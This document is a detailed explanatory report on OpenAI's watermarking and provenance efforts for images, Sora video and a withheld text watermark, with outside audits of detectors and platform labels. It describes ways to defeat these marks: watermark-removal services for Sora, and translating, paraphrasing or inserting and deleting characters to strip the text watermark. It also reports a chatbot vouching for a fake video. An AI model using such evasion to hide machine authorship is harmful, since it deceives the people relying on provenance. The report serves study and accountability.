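# OpenAI's record on watermarking: images, video and text

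## What OpenAI promised, and how it labels images

OpenAI is the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT and systems that generate images, audio and video. Their output can pass for a photograph, a recording or a person's own writing. Since February 2024, OpenAI has marked some of it to show where it came from, starting with images. The company also built a watermark for text but did not release it. In October 2026 it announced a new one, textGrain, which is on by default only in the European Union.

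Content provenance is information about where a piece of content came from and how it was made or edited. Metadata can store this information in the file alongside the content, as it does the date and camera model of a digital photograph. It can hold a good deal of detail, but removing it leaves the picture unchanged. A watermark is a signal in the content itself, either visible, like a logo in the corner, or so faint that only software can detect it. A classifier is a model that has learned from many examples what AI output tends to look like. It guesses from an item's features whether AI made it, so it doesn't need an added signal.

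A detector's detection rate is the share of watermarked items it finds, and its false positive rate is the share of unmarked items it wrongly reports as marked. A classifier doesn't look for a watermark, so its rates are the share of AI-made items it finds and the share of other items it wrongly reports as AI-made. Both rates are needed to judge a detector, because a detector that flags everything has a perfect detection rate.

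### The promise of July 2023

In July 2023 OpenAI and several other AI companies accepted a list of voluntary commitments coordinated by the White House. Under the fifth item in The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies would develop and deploy ways for users to tell whether "audio or visual content" is AI-generated, using provenance, watermarking or both. The item does not mention text. Dawn reported that a White House official told reporters at the time that the promise "applies to audio and visual content". OpenAI therefore did not break any term of this document when it later withheld its text watermark.

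The promise has further limits. It covers only models more powerful than the best at the time (for images, the benchmark was OpenAI's own DALL-E 2), and only systems that a company introduces after it has developed a watermarking method. It excludes the default voices of AI assistants and content that people can readily distinguish from reality. The mark has to identify the service or model but need not identify the user. The companies also promised to develop tools or APIs (interfaces that let other software use a service) to determine whether their systems had created a particular item.

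### How a Content Credential works

OpenAI promised "provenance, watermarking, or both", which allowed it to start with metadata alone, and it did so for images. It adopted an existing standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which defines Content Credentials, a signed metadata record embedded in the file. C2PA is an industry group formed in February 2021, and its backers include Adobe, Microsoft, Intel and the BBC.

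The software that generates an image also creates its record at the same time. C2PA recommends writing a record at a significant event, such as the creation of a file or its export from an editing program, and otherwise as rarely as possible, because signing takes work. The generating software writes a set of assertions about which tool made the file, when, and by what kind of action. It also computes and adds a hash of the file, a short string of characters that changes if the underlying data change. The hash ties the record to that particular image, a link C2PA calls a hard binding.

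The software then gathers the assertions into a claim and signs it with a private key that only the signer holds. *Content Credentials*, C2PA's technical specification, calls the whole bundle a manifest and bases trust in it on the signer's identity. A certificate links the key to that identity, and a recognised authority vouches for the certificate. Secure websites rely on the same technology (C2PA, 2025).

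When someone edits the image, the software adds to the image's history. The earlier version becomes an "ingredient" of the new one and keeps its own provenance, so the history can be traced back to each ingredient's creation, according to C2PA. OpenAI demonstrated this with a pixel-art caterpillar from DALL-E 3, its image model at the time. After a user added a Santa hat, the updated credential listed the tool, the edit and a change of file format.

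A reader can check all this by opening the file in a validator, such as the one on the Content Credentials website. The validator checks the signature, the time-stamp, the current validity of the signer's certificate, the assertions and the ingredients. Finally, it compares the hash in the record with the image itself.

Such a record is hard to forge. Anyone can type "made with OpenAI" into a file, but without OpenAI's private key the signature will not match OpenAI's certificate. A genuine OpenAI record copied onto another picture fails the comparison of hashes. But a valid signature does not make the assertions true. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes how a manifest that claims human authorship can validate over AI-generated pixels. An attacker can also strip one record and attach another with different assertions. *Verifying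 Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) finds only two security claims in the C2PA specifications, that validators can detect tampering with the credentials and that they can detect changes to certain parts of the file, and criticizes advocates for sometimes promising more. False assertions are less of a concern for the statement "an OpenAI tool made this", since OpenAI has little to gain by signing it falsely. The greater risk is that someone will remove that statement and substitute a false account of the image's origin.

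Removing the metadata takes no skill. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and most social platforms discard it when they process an upload. A record may be missing because the picture is a screenshot of an OpenAI image, because it came from an AI tool that never wrote one, or because it is an ordinary photograph from a camera that does not support the standard. Its absence is therefore no evidence that a picture is real. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches the same view and treats credentials as one of several defences, alongside watermarks and logging.

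### DALL-E 3, and a bill in California

OpenAI began attaching Content Credentials to DALL-E 3 images in February 2024, in both ChatGPT and its API. The web version changed at once, and mobile users were to follow by 12 February, VentureBeat reported. Existing images did not receive credentials, and the credentials are visible only when someone inspects the file. They made files about 3–5% larger through the API and 32% larger in ChatGPT, according to McKay in *OpenAI Says DALL·E 3 to Adopt C2PA Standard for Image Metadata*. OpenAI's help page warned that such metadata is "not a silver bullet", that most social media platforms remove it, and that an image without it might or might not have come from ChatGPT.

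On 7 May 2024 OpenAI joined C2PA's steering committee, whose other members included Adobe, the BBC, Google, Microsoft and Sony (C2PA, 2024). OpenAI later extended Content Credentials to its video generator, Sora.

OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), posted the same day, introduced a classifier that detects DALL-E 3 images without using metadata. In internal tests, an early version identified about 98% of DALL-E 3 images and wrongly flagged fewer than about 0.5% of non-AI images. Compression, cropping and saturation changes hardly affected its performance, but some other edits reduced it. The classifier was worse at telling generators apart, and attributed roughly 5–10% of other AI models' images to DALL-E 3.

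Those figures are good for a classifier, but not good enough to justify accusing someone of using DALL-E 3. Suppose 10,000 images contain 100 from DALL-E 3 and 9,900 real photographs. At the stated rates, the classifier would flag 98 of the DALL-E 3 images and may flag nearly 50 of the photographs, in which case about one flag in three would be wrong. OpenAI offered the tool to research labs and research-oriented journalism nonprofits for feedback, which seems appropriate given what it could do.

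That August, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the California legislator Buffy Wicks in support of AB 3211, a bill to require labels on AI-generated content, as Tong reported in *OpenAI supports California AI bill requiring 'watermarking' of synthetic content* (2024). The bill's June version required imperceptible and "maximally indelible" watermarks containing provenance data, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024). This went further than OpenAI's own practice at the time, since its images carried metadata that a screenshot would remove.

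The Assembly passed the bill by 62 votes to 0, but it never became law. On 31 August, the last day of the session, the Senate moved it to the inactive file at Senator Gonzalez's request, according to CalMatters' *AB 3211* (2024). The governor signed a different bill, SB 942, on 19 September. CCIA, a technology industry association, summarised that law's main requirements as free detection tools and clear disclosures in AI-generated content.

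### A watermark under the metadata

For two years, then, an OpenAI image had no mark left once it lost its metadata. On 19 May 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced three measures to address this. The company had gone through C2PA's conformance programme, which gives platforms a trusted way to read its records and pass them on. It was adding SynthID, Google DeepMind's invisible watermark, to images from ChatGPT, the API and its coding tool Codex. It also opened a preview of a web page where anyone could upload an image and check it for either signal.

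SynthID watermarks an image after it has been generated. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes two neural networks. The encoder makes slight changes to the image, and the decoder later checks a suspect image for the resulting pattern, without needing the original or the prompt. Because the method doesn't involve the generator, it works with any company's model, so a rival of Google's can use it. The watermark can also carry a payload, a short string of bits that distinguishes, for example, one model or service from another.

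The DeepMind team measured robustness by setting the decoder's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of unmarked images, then altering marked images in various ways and counting how many the decoder missed. SynthID-O, the version available to partners, did better than the other methods it was compared with. These are the developer's results for its own product, and they do not measure what OpenAI deployed. Gowal and colleagues say that perfect security is impossible, and they aim to make the mark hard to remove or fake.

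On 31 July 2026 OpenAI extended SynthID to supported audio, began accepting audio files on its verification page, and gave developers access to the check through an API. This fulfilled the "tools or APIs" part of the 2023 promise on any reading, though the web page had taken 34 months to reach the public. California's SB 942, which took effect on 2 August 2026, eleven weeks after the preview opened, probably helped bring this about.

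Using both a watermark and metadata on images helps because the two fail under different conditions. A screenshot removes the metadata, but the watermark may survive, and a checker can then still learn that OpenAI's tools made the image, though not when they made it or what edits followed. Metadata is a less reliable backup for the watermark, because many of the operations that degrade a watermark also discard metadata. Still, an image may keep a readable history after heavy changes to its pixels if the editor preserved the metadata, and OpenAI images that predate the watermark have only metadata. Audio has no such backup, since OpenAI's help page lists only SynthID for sound files, and the page warns that the check can fail on short or heavily modified clips.

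OpenAI presents its watermark only as a sign of origin, but a watermark could also be used to recover lost information. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) describes using a surviving watermark to find a fuller record stored elsewhere. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) counts this kind of recovery, along with a valid manifest, among the checks that deserve the highest confidence.

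If the verification page finds a signal, OpenAI's tools generated or exported the file. The picture may still be misleading, edited or out of context, and the result does not identify who made it. If the page finds no signal, the result is inconclusive. Anyone who wants a visible mark on an image must ask for one in the prompt.

### What outside tests found

Ali (2026), of the Alan Turing Institute in London, reports the most direct test of OpenAI's watermark in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*. Ali collected 200 images that X users had attributed to GPT-Image-2, an OpenAI model released on 21 April 2026, and 200 Flickr photographs from 2014 or earlier, then ran them all through OpenAI's page. It flagged none of the photographs. This is reassuring, but the sample is far too small to confirm a false positive rate like 0.1%, since the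 actual rate could still be as high as 1.83%.

The page found a watermark in 36 of the 200 AI images. None of the 145 images posted before 25 April had one, compared with 36 of the 55 posted from that day on. OpenAI was evidently switching the watermark on that week, well before it told anyone. The other 19 images may have come from accounts that did not have the watermark yet, been made earlier in the week, or lost it after they were made, so 36 out of 200 is not a reliable detection rate. X had stripped the Content Credentials metadata from all 200 images, but at least 36 watermarks survived the same upload.

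Ali also ran the same images through four classifiers, which can still be used when both marks are missing. The best, from Hive, caught 168 of the 200 AI images and flagged no photographs. An open-source model caught 169 but wrongly flagged 38 photographs. Requiring at least two of the five detectors (the four classifiers and SynthID) to flag an image gave 183 correct detections and four false ones. For images without a mark, agreement between detectors is a better basis for suspicion than any single score.

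Evidence on SynthID outside OpenAI is more mixed. In July 2026 the fact-checking site Snopes used it to expose a fake hospital picture of Senator Mitch McConnell. The mark had survived screenshots across platforms, according to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. In October the British fact-checkers at Full Fact (2026) found that Google's detector had reported five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, though the people who posted them said otherwise. Google updated the detector. The episode concerns Google's software rather than OpenAI's page, but on 7 October Google opened to everyone a SynthID website that also reads OpenAI's marks, as Simons reported in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (2026). Users must log in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account.

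Some failures have come from putting a chatbot between the user and the detector. The Intercept (2026) asked Google's Gemini about one image several times and got contradictory answers. Lead Stories (2026) found that Gemini carried the result for one file over to the next within a single chat, and suspected that the chatbot was mixing up the detector's output. OpenAI's separate page avoids that problem. Before the page existed, ChatGPT itself failed to recognise a fake it had produced moments earlier, in a New York Times test reprinted in The Star's *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026).

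The page doesn't accept video, and journalists have resorted to uploading screenshots of clips, EBU Spotlight (2026) reported. Still, OpenAI was ahead of much of the industry in having such a page. In August 2026, Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, and the human rights group WITNESS looked at 13 companies, including OpenAI. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector, and among the others, only one detector identified every test image from its own company's generator.

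### Whether anyone sees the label

Most people will never upload a picture to a verification page. They depend on the platform showing the picture to read its mark and display a label, which OpenAI only partly controls. In 2025, Indicator tested how well platforms do this by publishing 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169, about a third. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos from its own in-app tool.

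In a second audit, in March 2026, Indicator tested more than 200 items made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest now labelled 67%, YouTube roughly half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. But LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every OpenAI image and video in the test, according to IPTC (2026), the press industry body that maintains a widely used metadata standard.

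The reasons are mostly mundane. Pinterest could read the simpler form of C2PA record that OpenAI writes but not Google's more complex one. Instagram seems to look for IPTC's older metadata tag and ignore C2PA, so it can leave an OpenAI image unlabeled even when the image carries a valid signed record. IPTC advises AI companies to write both kinds of metadata into every file.

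## Visible watermarks on Sora videos, and their removal

The marks OpenAI puts on images by default are useful only if someone reads them with software, whereas anyone watching a clip can see a visible logo, on any site. The logo also survives when somebody films the screen with a phone, which would remove a Content Credential. But it covers only part of the picture, and people who want to get rid of it can see where it is and crop it out or paint over it. A logo also has no signature, so in principle anyone could paste one onto genuine footage to make it look fake.

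OpenAI put a visible logo on videos made with Sora, which generated short, realistic clips from written descriptions. It previewed Sora in February 2024 and released it on 9 December that year to subscribers of ChatGPT Plus, at $20 a month, and ChatGPT Pro, at $200 a month.

### The first Sora

OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024) called the safeguards "imperfect". Every video had C2PA metadata, as the company had promised that May, and videos also had an animated logo by default. OpenAI had also built an internal search tool for its investigators to check whether a clip came from Sora. The tool used the technical attributes of Sora's videos, so it could in principle recognise a clip that had lost both its logo and its metadata. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's Sora is here* called the metadata and the search tool "an important start", though incomplete.

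Before Sora's release, more than 300 people in over 60 countries tried it, and some of the artists among them explained how a visible mark limited their work. OpenAI therefore made the logo the default but let paying users download videos without it, with the metadata still attached, according to its *Sora System Card* (2024), the safety document for the release. PetaPixel reported in *OpenAI’s Sora AI Video Generator Arrives* (2024) that only Pro subscribers had this option, but that everyone else could crop the logo out because it sat in the bottom right corner.

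The exception made sense for filmmakers, who can hardly use footage with another company's logo on it. But it left their files with only the metadata, which most social media platforms remove.

### Sora 2 and its exceptions

Sora 2 followed on 30 September 2025, with synchronised sound and an iPhone app built around a social feed. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) stated that "at launch, all outputs carry a visible watermark". It also promised C2PA metadata on all Sora videos and described internal search tools that could trace a clip by its images or its audio. The logo, a small cloud with cartoon eyes beside the word "Sora", now moved around the frame. This improved on a logo in a fixed corner, because cropping it out meant losing more of the picture.

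OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) made a narrower promise. It covered only OpenAI's own website and app, its "first-party" products, and promised the logo only on videos downloaded from them. The version of Sora for software developers, which the promise did not cover, added neither the logo nor the metadata, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025).

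The words "at launch" also mattered, because around 11 October, less than two weeks after the release, users began reporting new videos without the logo, and OpenAI had made no announcement, according to Roboin Blog's *OpenAI removes watermarks from Sora-generated videos* (2025). Roboin is a small blog relaying users' reports, but that same month The Washington Post found in OpenAI's documentation that Pro subscribers could download some videos without the logo.

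By March 2026 OpenAI had changed its description of the watermark. According to *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), "many outputs" carried the moving logo, which now included the creator's name, and videos made from uploaded photographs of people would always carry it when shared. Keeping the logo on these videos was sensible if OpenAI was going to relax the rule, since they could do the most direct harm to a real person.

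The metadata may also have had gaps. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, a user described testing Sora 2 downloads with two C2PA checking tools. The tools found no credentials on a video with the visible logo, but did find them on a video that a Pro subscriber had downloaded without it. This contradicts OpenAI's statement that all Sora videos embed the metadata. It is one person's test of one download route, and The Washington Post did find credentials on the clip it generated. Still, if the result held for ordinary downloads, most users were getting either the logo or the metadata but not both, and removing the logo would have left nothing in the file to identify its source.

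### Removal within days

Within about a week of Sora 2's launch, half a dozen websites were offering to remove the logo. 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* tested three of them, and each removed it seamlessly in seconds. In *OpenAI’s Sora* (2025), an analysis for NewsGuard, which tracks false claims online, Rubinson and Chomnalez found that a fourth service took about four minutes and left slight blurring where the logo had been. They thought an unsuspecting viewer could still take the result for real footage. A journalist at Indicator instead cropped the moving logo out of a fake video of a fire and briefly posted it on Instagram, LinkedIn and YouTube, none of which labelled it.

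Hany Farid, an expert on manipulated images at the University of California, Berkeley, told 404 Media that the removal services were "predictable", since others had appeared within hours of earlier video generators. Farid thought OpenAI was fairly good at using watermarks and Content Credentials, but expected someone else to release a model without them soon. Rachel Tobac, who runs the security company SocialProof Security, called a watermark "the bare minimum" and, like Farid, did not see easy removal as a reason to drop the logo. She wanted social media companies to detect AI videos when users upload them.

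The logo can probably still inform a large audience, because most people who share a clip are not trying to deceive anyone and have no reason to remove it. It offers much less protection against deliberate deception, because removing it was free and took minutes. Tobac pointed to an AI-generated video of a woman proposing to a stranger on a train. One copy without a logo had almost 5 million likes on TikTok.

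OpenAI did not respond to 404 Media. When NewsGuard asked about false claims made with Sora, OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix listed the moving logo, the metadata and the internal search tools, but did not answer the question about how easily people could remove the logo.

Rubinson and Chomnalez identified three Sora videos that people had shared as evidence that police had pepper-sprayed left-wing protesters. The videos drew millions of views across X, Instagram and TikTok, and many users appeared to believe them even though all three still had the logo. One likely reason is that the logo shows the product's name without indicating that the video is artificial, so someone who has never heard of Sora could take it for the name of a channel. OpenAI could have put the words "AI-generated" beside its logo. Research by Arosha Bandara and Dilrukshi Gamage, which The Washington Post described, found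 that labelling content this way was effective at informing people that it was fake.

### Eight platforms, one hidden notice

Once the logo is gone, the metadata is supposed to let a platform recognise and label the video. In October 2025 The Washington Post tested whether platforms did so. Its reporters generated a video with Sora and confirmed that the file contained Content Credentials naming OpenAI as the issuer and generative AI as the method. They then posted it on eight major social platforms with the default settings.

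All eight platforms removed the credentials. Only YouTube gave viewers any indication that the video was artificial, and its notice, "Altered or synthetic content", was in the description, where viewers had to click to find it.

The test used only one clip, so it can't show how often YouTube would have labelled others. The New York Times later found dozens of Sora videos on YouTube without the automatic label (reprinted in The Star as *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready*, 2025). Some labels appeared only after thousands or even millions of people had watched. The report attributed YouTube's labels to an "invisible watermark" in Sora videos. That may mean the C2PA metadata, the only invisible mark named in OpenAI's launch documents for Sora.

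The loss of the credentials is the more serious result, because anyone who downloaded the clip from one of the eight platforms got a file without its signed history, and later viewers could not check it. The platforms were responsible for that part of the failure. Some of them had improved their labelling by the audit of March 2026, only weeks before Sora ended.

### Asking a chatbot

In another test for NewsGuard, Chomnalez and Marchl (*AI Fools Itself*, 2026) examined how well chatbots help users identify Sora videos as fake. They made 20 Sora videos, each presenting a claim NewsGuard had already found to be false, and used a free service to remove the logo from a copy of each. They uploaded both versions to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. For every video they asked whether it was real and, separately, whether it was AI-generated, which gave 40 prompts per chatbot for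 each version. A refusal to answer counted as a failure because it would not have told the user that the video was fake.

| Chatbot | Failure rate without the logo | Failure rate with the logo |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% |

The videos were almost the same apart from the logo, so the logo probably explains most of the difference. The chatbots cited the logo as evidence in most of their successful answers, and it also seemed to make them search more thoroughly for fact checks. But Grok mistook one marked video for a report from "Sora News", an organisation that does not exist.

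ChatGPT did badly at identifying Sora videos because it could not check for OpenAI's provenance signals. Felix told NewsGuard that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated, but ChatGPT's answers mentioned this limitation in only 2.5% of tests. It described one fake video without a watermark, which showed an immigration agent arresting a six-year-old, as consistent with or confirmed by news sources.

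These rates apply to 20 videos about false news claims, and the two questions about each video are not independent tests. The rates don't measure how often chatbots fail on Sora videos in general. But the gap between the two versions is so large that a bigger sample is unlikely to reverse it.

### One layer among several

OpenAI never presented the logo as sufficient. It acknowledged in its system cards for both versions of Sora that there is no single solution to provenance, and it described its approach as layered. In December 2025 the Business & Human Rights Centre, which tracks companies' conduct, asked OpenAI to respond to criticism that the logo was very easy to hide. OpenAI replied that deceptive content "requires an ecosystem-wide effort", as quoted in the Centre's *Generative AI companies respond to allegations of prioritising profits*.

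This defence has some merit. OpenAI could not make TikTok or X preserve its metadata, and Farid's point about rival models means that marks on Sora alone could never have made online video trustworthy. But layers help only if one still works for the person who needs it after the others have failed. Suppose someone removed the logo from a Sora clip and posted it on one of the eight platforms in the Post's test. The platform would remove any remaining metadata. OpenAI's internal search could perhaps still identify the clip, but a viewer, a journalist or the person shown in the video could not use that search.

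OpenAI may have kept the search private because a public detector lets a forger keep altering a video until the detector no longer recognises it. But the company opened a public image checker in May 2026, so it evidently did not consider this risk decisive for images. It could also have given a limited group of fact-checkers access to the video search, as it had offered its DALL-E 3 classifier to selected researchers in 2024.

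OpenAI also weakened these protections itself by letting some subscribers download videos without the logo and giving developers a version with neither the logo nor metadata. The exception for subscribers had a reasonable purpose, but the one for developers is harder to defend because OpenAI could have attached metadata without changing the picture.

### The end of Sora

On 24 March 2026, a day after OpenAI published its revised safety page, the company announced that it would close Sora. It wanted to narrow its focus, and Sora was using much of its scarce computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The research team would work on simulating the physical world for robotics. The website and app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI scheduled developers' access to end on 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

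Sora's app closed about three weeks before OpenAI opened its public checker, which does not cover video. Copies of Sora videos remain online, and closing the product did not make the unmarked ones easier to identify.

OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), the original launch page, now directs visitors to image creation in ChatGPT. The closest current product to Sora is probably Images 2.6, which OpenAI released on 4 November 2026 and which can make GIFs, short silent animations. OpenAI's *C2PA in ChatGPT images* warns that coverage by its provenance signals can vary by product and file type. A GIF may therefore not carry the same marks as a still image.

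## The text watermark OpenAI built and withheld

Text is harder to mark than an image or a video. It has no pixels to adjust, and pasting it into another document usually removes any metadata. OpenAI first tried to recognise AI-written text without marking it. In January 2023, about two months after releasing ChatGPT, it put a free classifier online.

The tool performed poorly. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports that, on a "challenge set" of English texts, it identified 26% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones. At those rates, if a university checked 1,000 essays and a chatbot had written 100 of them, the classifier would catch 26 of the 100 and flag 81 essays written by students, so about three out of four flags would be wrong.

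OpenAI warned that the classifier was very unreliable below 1,000 characters, did much worse in languages other than English and was sometimes confidently wrong, and that nobody should base a decision mainly on it. In a case study for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that publishes guidelines on synthetic media, OpenAI (2024) explained that it released the tool anyway because teachers and others were asking for guidance and rival detectors were circulating without a clear account of their limits. According to the case study, OpenAI withdrew the classifier on 20 July 2023 because of feedback about its low accuracy and concern that people would rely on it for consequential decisions despite the warnings.

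### Aaronson's scheme

By then OpenAI had a prototype of a better method, a watermark in the model's choice of words. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, had joined the company on leave in 2022 to work on AI safety. He proposed the watermark and described it in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* that November, shortly before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI could instead have stored everything its models wrote and searched it later, but Aaronson worried that the results might reveal what other people had used the model for.

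A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the server normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson's scheme doesn't change the probabilities, but it replaces the random pick with one that only looks random, made with a secret key that only OpenAI knows.

For each candidate token, a mathematical function turns the key, the few preceding tokens and the candidate itself into a number *r* between 0 and 1. Without the key, these numbers look random. The server then calculates *r*^(1/*p*) for each candidate, where *p* is the candidate's probability, and picks the one with the largest result, as Aaronson explained on the podcast AXRP (2023). Suppose the next word can only be "warm" or "cold":

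| Candidate | *p* | *r* | *r*^(1/*p*) | Score if chosen, −ln(1−*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| warm | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.315 | 0.69 |
| cold | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.572 | 1.61 |

"Warm" is the likelier word, but "cold" has a high enough *r* to win.

Choosing tokens this way doesn't distort the writing, which Aaronson has said people found surprising. The exponent penalizes unlikely tokens, so one with a small *p* is chosen only if its *r* is very close to 1. Taking logarithms shows that the token with the largest *r*^(1/*p*) is also the one with the smallest −ln(*r*)/*p*. If *r* is random, that quantity behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens *p* times a minute on average. When several such events could happen, the probability that a given one happens first is proportional to its rate. The rates here add up to 1, so each token is chosen with probability exactly *p*. Across many different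 contexts with these probabilities, the model still writes "warm" 60% of the time.

In this scheme, the same preceding tokens always produce the same values of *r*, so a repeated prompt could get an identical answer. Aaronson suggested mixing in some truly random picks to avoid this, which would weaken the watermark.

### How the detector finds it

The detector needs the text and the key, but not the prompt or the model's probabilities. It recalculates *r* for every token and adds up the scores, −ln(1−*r*). In unmarked text, *r* is unrelated to the choice of words, so the scores average 1 per token. In watermarked text, tokens with a high *r* appear more often, so the average is higher, about 1.49 for choices like the one between "warm" and "cold".

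One high score proves nothing, because a person could also have written "cold". Watermarked text is easier to identify when the passage is longer. If every choice in a text were as open as that one, 25 tokens of unmarked text would score about 25, with a standard deviation of 5, and 25 tokens of watermarked text would score about 37. Roughly 1% of unmarked passages would score that high by luck. At 400 tokens, the averages are 400 and 595, and the standard deviation for unmarked text is only 20, so an unmarked passage would almost never reach the watermarked average by luck.

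The watermark is weaker in real text because many tokens are nearly forced. Aaronson noted that after "The ball rolls down the", the model gives "hill" a probability above 99%. Such a token is chosen whatever its *r* is, so its score averages 1, as in unmarked text. Entropy measures how open the choice is, and a forced choice has almost none. If nine in ten of those 400 tokens were completely forced, the watermarked average would fall to about 420, too close to the unmarked average of 400 to be useful.

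Aaronson proved that the amount of text his detector needs grows with the inverse square of the average entropy, so halving the entropy means four times as much text. Lattimore (2026), in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, has since proposed a different score that should, in theory, need less. But no scoring rule can detect this kind of watermark in text that leaves the model no alternatives, such as a list of prime numbers. Aaronson thinks detection should work for most computer code, since there are many ways to name variables and order steps.

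Jan Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built the prototype, and a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal. The watermark could also withstand light editing. In the version Aaronson described in 2023, each score depended on a sequence of five tokens, so replacing one token affected at most five scores. Rewriting the whole text with another AI model removed the watermark, as did asking for an essay in French and putting it through Google Translate.

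The key had to stay secret because anyone who had it could keep revising a text until the watermark disappeared, or add the watermark to text that OpenAI's models never wrote. So only OpenAI could run the detector or decide who else could use it.

### The Wall Street Journal's report

Aaronson hoped in 2022 that OpenAI would include the watermark in future releases. In April 2023, he said the company was still weighing the pros and cons. In August 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had a method for detecting ChatGPT's writing, which had been debated internally for about two years and ready for about one. "It's just a matter of pressing a button," an unnamed person told the newspaper, in a passage that OODA Loop reproduced.

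The tool came out of Aaronson's work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector* (2024), which summarised the Journal's findings. OpenAI has described the tool only as "a text watermarking method", so it may differ in detail from the scheme above.

The Journal reported that the method was 99.9% effective, given enough new text from ChatGPT. That is plausible for long passages with plenty of entropy. But if the figure is a detection rate, it lacks a matching false positive rate. It could instead be the confidence level of a positive result, which is how Aaronson has used the same number. Either way, it doesn't apply to a short answer or a heavily edited essay.

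The Journal also described two surveys from April 2023, as quoted in Willison (2024), *There’s a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*. In the first, which OpenAI commissioned, people worldwide supported the idea of an AI detection tool by four to one. This was probably the poll of 18,000 people in nine countries that OpenAI mentioned in its case study. In the second, 69% of the ChatGPT users surveyed expected cheating detection tools to produce false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use the chatbot less "if it deployed watermarks and a rival didn't".

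The Journal paraphrased the questions, and small changes in wording could matter here. But the condition about a rival is important, and The Decoder's summary left it out. The result suggests what OpenAI might lose by acting alone. It gives little idea of how users would react if every chatbot watermarked its text, and people often don't do what they say they will in surveys. As context for the 69% figure, OpenAI's own classifier was still online in April 2023 and had wrongly flagged 9% of human texts in the company's tests, so users had good reason to expect false accusations from detectors. A watermark with a much lower error rate might have changed some minds.

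The two surveys are compatible because people in general would gain from knowing what a chatbot wrote, while the watermark would reveal when ChatGPT's users had used a chatbot to write.

### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI responded in an update, dated 4 August 2024, to its May post about image provenance. The company confirmed that the watermark existed and called it "highly accurate", even against localised changes such as paraphrasing, but gave several reasons for caution.

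The first was that people could evade the watermark. Someone could translate the text, have another AI model reword it, or ask ChatGPT to put a special character between every two words and then delete the characters. The last trick works on Aaronson's scheme because the server chose each word using numbers that depended on the special characters, and once they are gone, the detector calculates different numbers. OpenAI said these methods made the watermark "trivial" for bad actors to get around.

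Aaronson agrees that these methods work. How much they matter depends on whom the watermark is meant to catch. A propaganda operation producing thousands of posts would only have to set up a rewording step once to apply it to all of them, while a student rushing to meet a deadline may not bother to reword an answer or know how to remove the watermark.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, made this case in August 2026 by pointing to Pangram, a commercial classifier that anyone can use. A cheat could keep changing a text until Pangram classified it as human-written, but Mowshowitz's impression is that almost nobody does, and that people get caught. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since people who evade a detector don't show up as cases. Still, it's hard to believe that everyone who copies from a chatbot would do this, and someone who rewrites the whole text by hand has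 at least done some of the work.

Two objections remain despite this argument. Willison pointed out that by 2024 a determined cheat could use a capable model without a watermark. Mowshowitz's own main worry was that somebody who had removed the mark could present the negative result as proof of innocence. A school could address the second objection by treating a negative result as inconclusive, as OpenAI now does on its image verification page. But a school can do little about the first unless other companies also mark their text.

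OpenAI's treatment of images also makes this reason less convincing. Six months earlier it had started attaching metadata to DALL-E 3 pictures, knowing that a screenshot would remove it. It evidently thought a mark that anyone could remove was still worth having on images. OpenAI continues to stress the limits of text watermarking, which its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls an early technology. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that with OpenAI's new watermark, textGrain, detection of 200-token passages falls from about 80% to 17% when a quarter of the words change. But textGrain is a different system from the one OpenAI withheld, and the drop is little evidence about how detection works on text that nobody edits.

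OpenAI's next concern was that a watermark could "stigmatize use of AI as a useful writing tool for non-native English speakers". This differs from the better-known problem that Liang and colleagues reported in 2023, when they found that classifiers wrongly flagged the work of non-native English writers. Classifiers rely on style, so they can mistake a person's plain English for a machine's. A watermark detector tests for a connection between the words and OpenAI's key, not for style, so non-native speakers who write without AI should face the same small risk of a false positive as native speakers.

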